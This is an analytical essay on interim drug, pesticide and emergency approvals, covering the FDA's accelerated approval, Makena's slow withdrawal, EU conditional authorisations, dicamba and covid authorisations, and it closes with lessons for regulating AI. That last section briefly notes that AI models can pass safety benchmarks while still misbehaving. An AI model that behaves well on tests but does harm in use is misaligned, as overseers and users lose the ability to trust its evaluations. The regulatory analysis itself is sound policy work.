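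Gleevec shows that a missing survival result does not prove that a drug is useless. But counting patients instead of drugs gives similar figures. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare used 90 cancer treatments under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Of these patients, 45% took a drug for a use that lengthened survival, 48% for a use that did not, and the effect on survival is unknown for the rest. The FDA converted 51 of the 90 approvals to regular approval, but only 25 of those 51 had evidence of longer survival.

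### What earlier access was worth

Naci and colleagues then combined the trial results with the numbers of patients to estimate how much life the early access had added. The total was about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or an average of five months per patient. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer drugs, produced 68% of the gain. Of the 90 uses, 41 added nothing and four probably shortened lives.

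According to the same industry commentary, a study funded by Johnson & Johnson, which makes cancer drugs, estimated that American patients gained a total of 263,000 years of life between 2006 and 2022 (range 148,000 to 368,000). That is about three and a half months for each of 911,000 patients, less than the independent estimate for Medicare. The two studies cover different years and patients, but the company's funding does not seem to have inflated the result.

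These figures resemble the worked example of a 5% trial, in which the regulator could not pick the good products in advance and gained by trying them all and keeping the ones that worked. The FDA's version is more expensive because it has no cap. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists usually consider reasonable. More than half of the money went on uses with no survival benefit.

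Early access costs less per year of life gained when the interim period is short. In a model by Naci and colleagues, limiting early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, cut the cost by about a third, to $179,000. Breast cancer drugs illustrate why. The three uses that improved survival spent an average of 16 months under interim approval, compared with 36 months for the three that did not. If all six had sold at the same rate, 69% of treatment during the interim period would have been for uses that did not improve survival.

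Supporters of accelerated approval often cite the FDA's statement that it has brought effective cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years earlier. That is how long companies typically take to convert an accelerated approval into a regular one, so a slower confirmatory trial makes the benefit look larger. The figure measures the benefit fairly only if the trials would have taken just as long without early sales. Some would have been quicker, because patients would have had no other way to get the drug, and others might never have started, because the company could not have paid for them.

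### Late trials and the 2022 law

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. At least one trial was overdue for 35 of these, and four approvals had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late approvals. Some of those drugs may well work, but the insurers were paying without knowing whether they did. The report understates the delays because it leaves out trials that finished late. A 2023 study reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, found that more than half of confirmatory studies missed their due date, with few consequences for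 the companies.

In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for features associated with quick conversion from provisional to full approval. They followed 102 uses of cancer medicines that the FDA had provisionally approved between 1992 and 2022 and later converted.

| Feature at the time of interim approval | Median years to conversion with it | Without it |
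|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial already under way | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Priority review by the FDA | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| No "boxed warning", the FDA's strongest safety label | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| At least a moderate benefit in the first trial | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The study tested 18 features, so chance alone would probably have produced about one apparent link. The links with a running trial and with boxed warnings are too strong for chance to be a likely explanation, but their cause is less clear. A company with a promising drug has good reason to start its trial early, so the drug's quality may explain part of the difference. The main comparison also leaves out the 34 uses that were still waiting for a decision.

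In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guide for companies, explains that once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. So before approval, the agency generally wants a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and patients already enrolled. Where recruitment would be especially hard after approval, it may require full enrolment first. It may make exceptions for very rare diseases, or for a vaccine that cannot be tested until there is an outbreak. Companies must report on progress about every six months, and the FDA can use a quicker procedure to revoke approval if they do not pursue the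 trial diligently.

There is only weak evidence that FDORA has led companies to start confirmatory trials earlier. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 new products given accelerated approval in 2023 had trials under way or completed. But in the sample studied by Tibau and colleagues, 79% already had a running trial before the law. At that rate, there would be a 29% chance that 10 or more of the 11 products had one. It is too early to say whether trials now finish sooner, because most conversions to full approval take about three years.

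Companies can also avoid the conditions if the FDA gives full approval on the same kind of evidence. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. The share based mainly on tumour shrinkage rose from 10% in the first five years to 43% in the last five, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 19%. Most approvals that relied on a stand-in measure were full approvals, which, unlike accelerated approvals, do not require a confirmatory trial. This trend began long before the 2022 law, but stricter conditions on interim approval achieve little if officials can grant full approval instead.

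### Why it took twelve years to withdraw Makena

In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The evidence came mainly from one trial, which doctors stopped early because the results looked very good. In that trial, 36% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo.

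Those results gave reason for caution. According to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*, the Makena researchers had expected 37% of untreated women to give birth early and hoped that the drug would reduce this to 25%. The women who took the drug did only about as well as the researchers had expected untreated women to do, and the placebo group did much worse than expected, perhaps by chance.

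The confirmatory trial had started in 2009, two years before approval, so Makena would have met a simple requirement to have a trial under way. But recruiting 1,708 women took until 2018. American women could get the drug from their doctors, and most of those who joined the trial lived in Russia and Ukraine. In the results, released in March 2019, 11.0% of women who took the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier.

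| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Interim approval | February 2011 | |
| Trial results | March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| FDA's drug centre proposes revocation | October 2020 | 19 months |
| Public hearing | October 2022 | 24 months |
| FDA revokes approval | April 2023 | 6 months |

Eight of the twelve years were spent waiting for the evidence, which a faster legal process could not have shortened. The other four resulted mostly from a procedure that entitled the maker to a full hearing and let it keep selling the drug in the meantime. The company argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk than American patients and that the drug might still help a high-risk group. This argument was not absurd, and in 2019 the FDA's outside advisers had favoured withdrawal by only nine votes to seven. At the 2022 hearing, the vote for withdrawal was 14 to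 1. The company then offered to stop selling the drug but asked for time so that current patients could finish their treatment. The FDA refused and announced that its decision took effect the same day.

The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* later examined how the FDA had made 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three, including Makena's. In all three, the agency had approved the drug despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. Internal objections were therefore a fairly good predictor of which approvals would go wrong, though this is based on only three cases.

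The gap between negative results and withdrawal ranged from 1 to 47 months for four cancer uses, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). The FDA first used its quicker withdrawal procedure on the myeloma drug Pepaxto. The agency made its final decision about seven months after proposing withdrawal in July 2023, compared with 30 months for Makena.

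Withdrawing approval for one use does not necessarily take a drug off the market. On 30 September 2026, after more than six years, the FDA withdrew approval of Zepzelca for lung cancer patients whose disease had returned after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug remains on sale for a different group of lung cancer patients, for whom the FDA approved it in October 2025. American doctors can still legally prescribe it for the old use, although insurers may refuse to pay.

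### Europe's yearly renewals

The European Union has offered interim approval, called conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. It lasts one year, and to renew it the company must apply and report its progress on the required studies. On paper, this is stricter than the American scheme, because approval lapses unless the European Commission, advised by the European Medicines Agency, extends it.

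The agency reported that 30 medicines received such an approval in the first ten years. Eleven later received full approval, after about four years on average, and companies withdrew two for commercial reasons. The Commission revoked none. This might mean that the agency chose well, or that yearly renewal had become a formality.

Research on cancer medicines by Hoekman, Boon and colleagues, published in 2015, gives some support to the less flattering explanation. They found that companies seldom planned for an interim approval from the start, and that it was often a fallback when the evidence was too weak for an ordinary approval. A company in that position may not have designed its confirmatory trial by the time the drug goes on sale, which in the United States is associated with slow conversion to ordinary approval.

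Later cases show that European revocation can be fast or very slow. Lartruvo, a drug for a rare cancer of soft tissue, received interim approval in November 2016, when its confirmatory trial had nearly finished recruiting. The trial failed in January 2019, and the European Commission revoked the approval that July. Translarna, for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in boys, received interim approval in 2014. Two later trials missed their main goals, but the evidence was ambiguous, patients had few alternatives, and families campaigned to keep the drug. The Commission kept renewing the approval each year and ended it only in March 2025.

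Courts can also delay the withdrawal of a provisional approval. In 2024, the European Commission revoked the approval of Ocaliva, a liver drug whose trial had failed, but a European court suspended the decision within days, and it took effect only in November. A German court similarly delayed withdrawal for the migraine app sinCephalea.

### Pesticides that owed data

Since 1978, American law has allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a new pesticide a conditional registration before all the safety studies are complete, if it judges that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest.

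In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA did not know how many conditional registrations it had. Agency records listed about two-thirds of all registered pesticides as conditional, but staff had used the label for many products whose makers owed no data. The EPA also had no reliable way to track whether companies had sent the studies they owed or whether its own scientists had reviewed them, so nobody could say how often the scheme had worked. The EPA said it was correcting the labels and planning an automated tracking system.

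Conditional approval can leave a product in use for years without the safety evidence that regulators required. The EPA approved the insecticide clothianidin in 2003 on condition that its maker, Bayer, study the long-term effects on honeybees. Bayer sent a field study in 2007, and the EPA at first accepted it. In 2010, when farmers had been sowing treated seed for years, the agency's scientists decided that the study had serious flaws and that they needed another.

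The EPA has since ended some interim approvals more firmly. When it approved the insecticide flubendiamide in 2008, the makers agreed in advance to cancel it if the agency found that it caused unreasonable harm. Studies then showed that it built up in streams and threatened small animals living on the stream bed. In January 2016, the EPA asked the makers to cancel it as agreed. Bayer refused, but in such cases the law limits the hearing mainly to whether the company has met its conditions and sets a deadline of 75 days. The agency's appeal board confirmed the cancellation that July.

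An expiry date did not work as well with dicamba, a weedkiller that drifts. In 2016, the EPA approved spraying it over soybeans and cotton bred to survive it, and set the approval to expire after two years. In 2017, drifting dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans. The EPA still extended the approval in 2018, with extra restrictions. A federal court struck down the approval in June 2020, but farmers had already planted tens of millions of acres of the resistant crops, and the EPA let them use existing stocks until the end of July. This is the kind of entrenchment Callander describes. The damage also made more farmers depend on the product, because they felt pressure to buy resistant seed as protection against their neighbours' spraying.

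### Emergency authorisations

During the covid-19 pandemic, the FDA revoked some emergency use authorisations within months. The agency can issue these for a product that "may be effective" while a declared emergency lasts, and it can revoke them without the kind of hearing that Makena's maker received.

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some hospital patients with covid-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after a large British trial called RECOVERY reported that 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those who received the usual care. RECOVERY enrolled more than 4,600 people for that comparison in under three months, while Makena's trial took nine years to enrol 1,708.

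Several things made revocation quick. Death within a month is easy to count and was common among hospital patients. University researchers ran the trial, so no company could delay it. The drugs were old and cheap, and no company had much revenue to defend. The law also let officials act at once. Few ordinary products have all these advantages, so revocation during the pandemic was probably faster than it will usually be.

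Johnson & Johnson's covid-19 vaccine is a better test case for rare harms. The FDA authorised it in February 2021 after a trial in which about 22,000 people received it. By 12 April, Americans had received 6.8 million doses, and doctors had reported six cases of an unusual kind of blood clot. Officials recommended a pause the next day and ended it ten days later, once they had warned doctors how to recognise and treat the condition. Even if none of the 22,000 people had developed a clot, the trial could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 7,300. Wide use revealed a risk of around one in a million because the clots were distinctive and health records showed who had been vaccinated and when.

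### Why comparing interim and ordinary approvals can mislead

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs* cites several studies finding that drugs from the FDA's faster routes, including accelerated approval, more often need new safety warnings later. These findings alone don't show that early approval makes drugs more dangerous, because the FDA uses the faster routes for different kinds of drugs. Most treat cancer, and cancer drugs tend to be toxic however they reach the market.

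Suppose that 40% of cancer drugs and 10% of other drugs eventually need a serious new warning, regardless of how they were approved. If cancer drugs make up 80% of interim approvals and 20% of ordinary ones, 34% of drugs with interim approval will need a warning, against 16% of the others. Interim approval would look about twice as dangerous even though it caused none of the difference. A fair comparison would have to match drugs by disease and severity, and it could still be biased because the FDA may have steered the more uncertain drugs towards interim approval.

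The choice of drugs also affects estimates of the scheme's benefit, because leaving out failures can only raise them. A conference abstract, *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, counted only drugs that were later converted to regular approval. It estimated that about 233,000 breast cancer patients gained more than 85,000 years without their disease getting worse, or over four months each. Naci and colleagues, who included the failures and measured survival, found that 31,000 Medicare patients with breast cancer gained about 1,650 years of life, or 19 days each. The studies also differ in their patients and measures, so the choice of drugs does not explain the whole gap.

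None of these studies measured what would have happened without interim approval. Researchers could estimate this better by comparing countries that gave the same drug interim approval with countries that waited for the trial, or by comparing drugs that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly failed to.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful lesson is that the confirmatory study should be running, with most of its participants enrolled, before the product goes on sale. Lartruvo's trial was nearly full at approval and produced a result in just over two years, while Makena's had barely begun recruiting and took eight years. This lesson applies well to AI. Before a bank's customers start using AI payment software, the regulator can require working logs and a randomly chosen group of customers who stay with human clerks for comparison. Such a group is hard to assemble later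 because few people want to go without a product that is available to everybody.

Only some AI products have clear outcome measures. Mistaken payments are easy to count, so a regulator could set a pass mark for them as firm as one based on survival rates. General-purpose models have no such measure, so regulators would have to rely on benchmark scores, which stand in for real outcomes as tumour shrinkage does in cancer trials. In OpenAI's own study, the usual safety tests predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall little better than chance, so a model could score well on benchmarks and still do harm. A regulator should therefore find out how well a benchmark predicts real incidents before accepting it as grounds for conversion. Accepting a second benchmark as grounds would repeat the FDA's weakest practice, converting drug approvals on a second stand-in measure.

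The medical timetable is too slow for products that change as often as AI models. Even with a trial already running, conversion took a median of 2.8 years, by which time an AI firm would usually have replaced the product. An AI regulator would need outcomes that show up within weeks, or the rule suggested earlier for carrying evidence over to updates. Medicine has a related problem. In the JAMA study, 62% of the converted cancer approvals covered a different use from the original, often an earlier stage of the disease. In those cases, the trial did not show whether the drug helped the patients who had received it first.

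The vaccine pause was possible because the people who had received the vaccine could be traced. A company that hosts its own model has comparable records, since it can see which account did what, but it may not learn what happened to the people affected. Most of the people harmed by dicamba were neighbours who had never bought it, and they often could not prove whose field it came from. People harmed by AI-written fraud are in a similar position, and a company could not identify them from its user records.

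The terms for ending a provisional approval depend less on the kind of product than its other features do. The makers of the pesticide flubendiamide agreed to the grounds for cancellation before they sold any, and the cancellation hearing could not reopen the whole question of whether the product was good. An AI regulator could write the same kind of terms into every interim approval if it had the legal power. This would be particularly useful for a product whose users will object to losing it, because the regulator can agree the terms before the product has any users.
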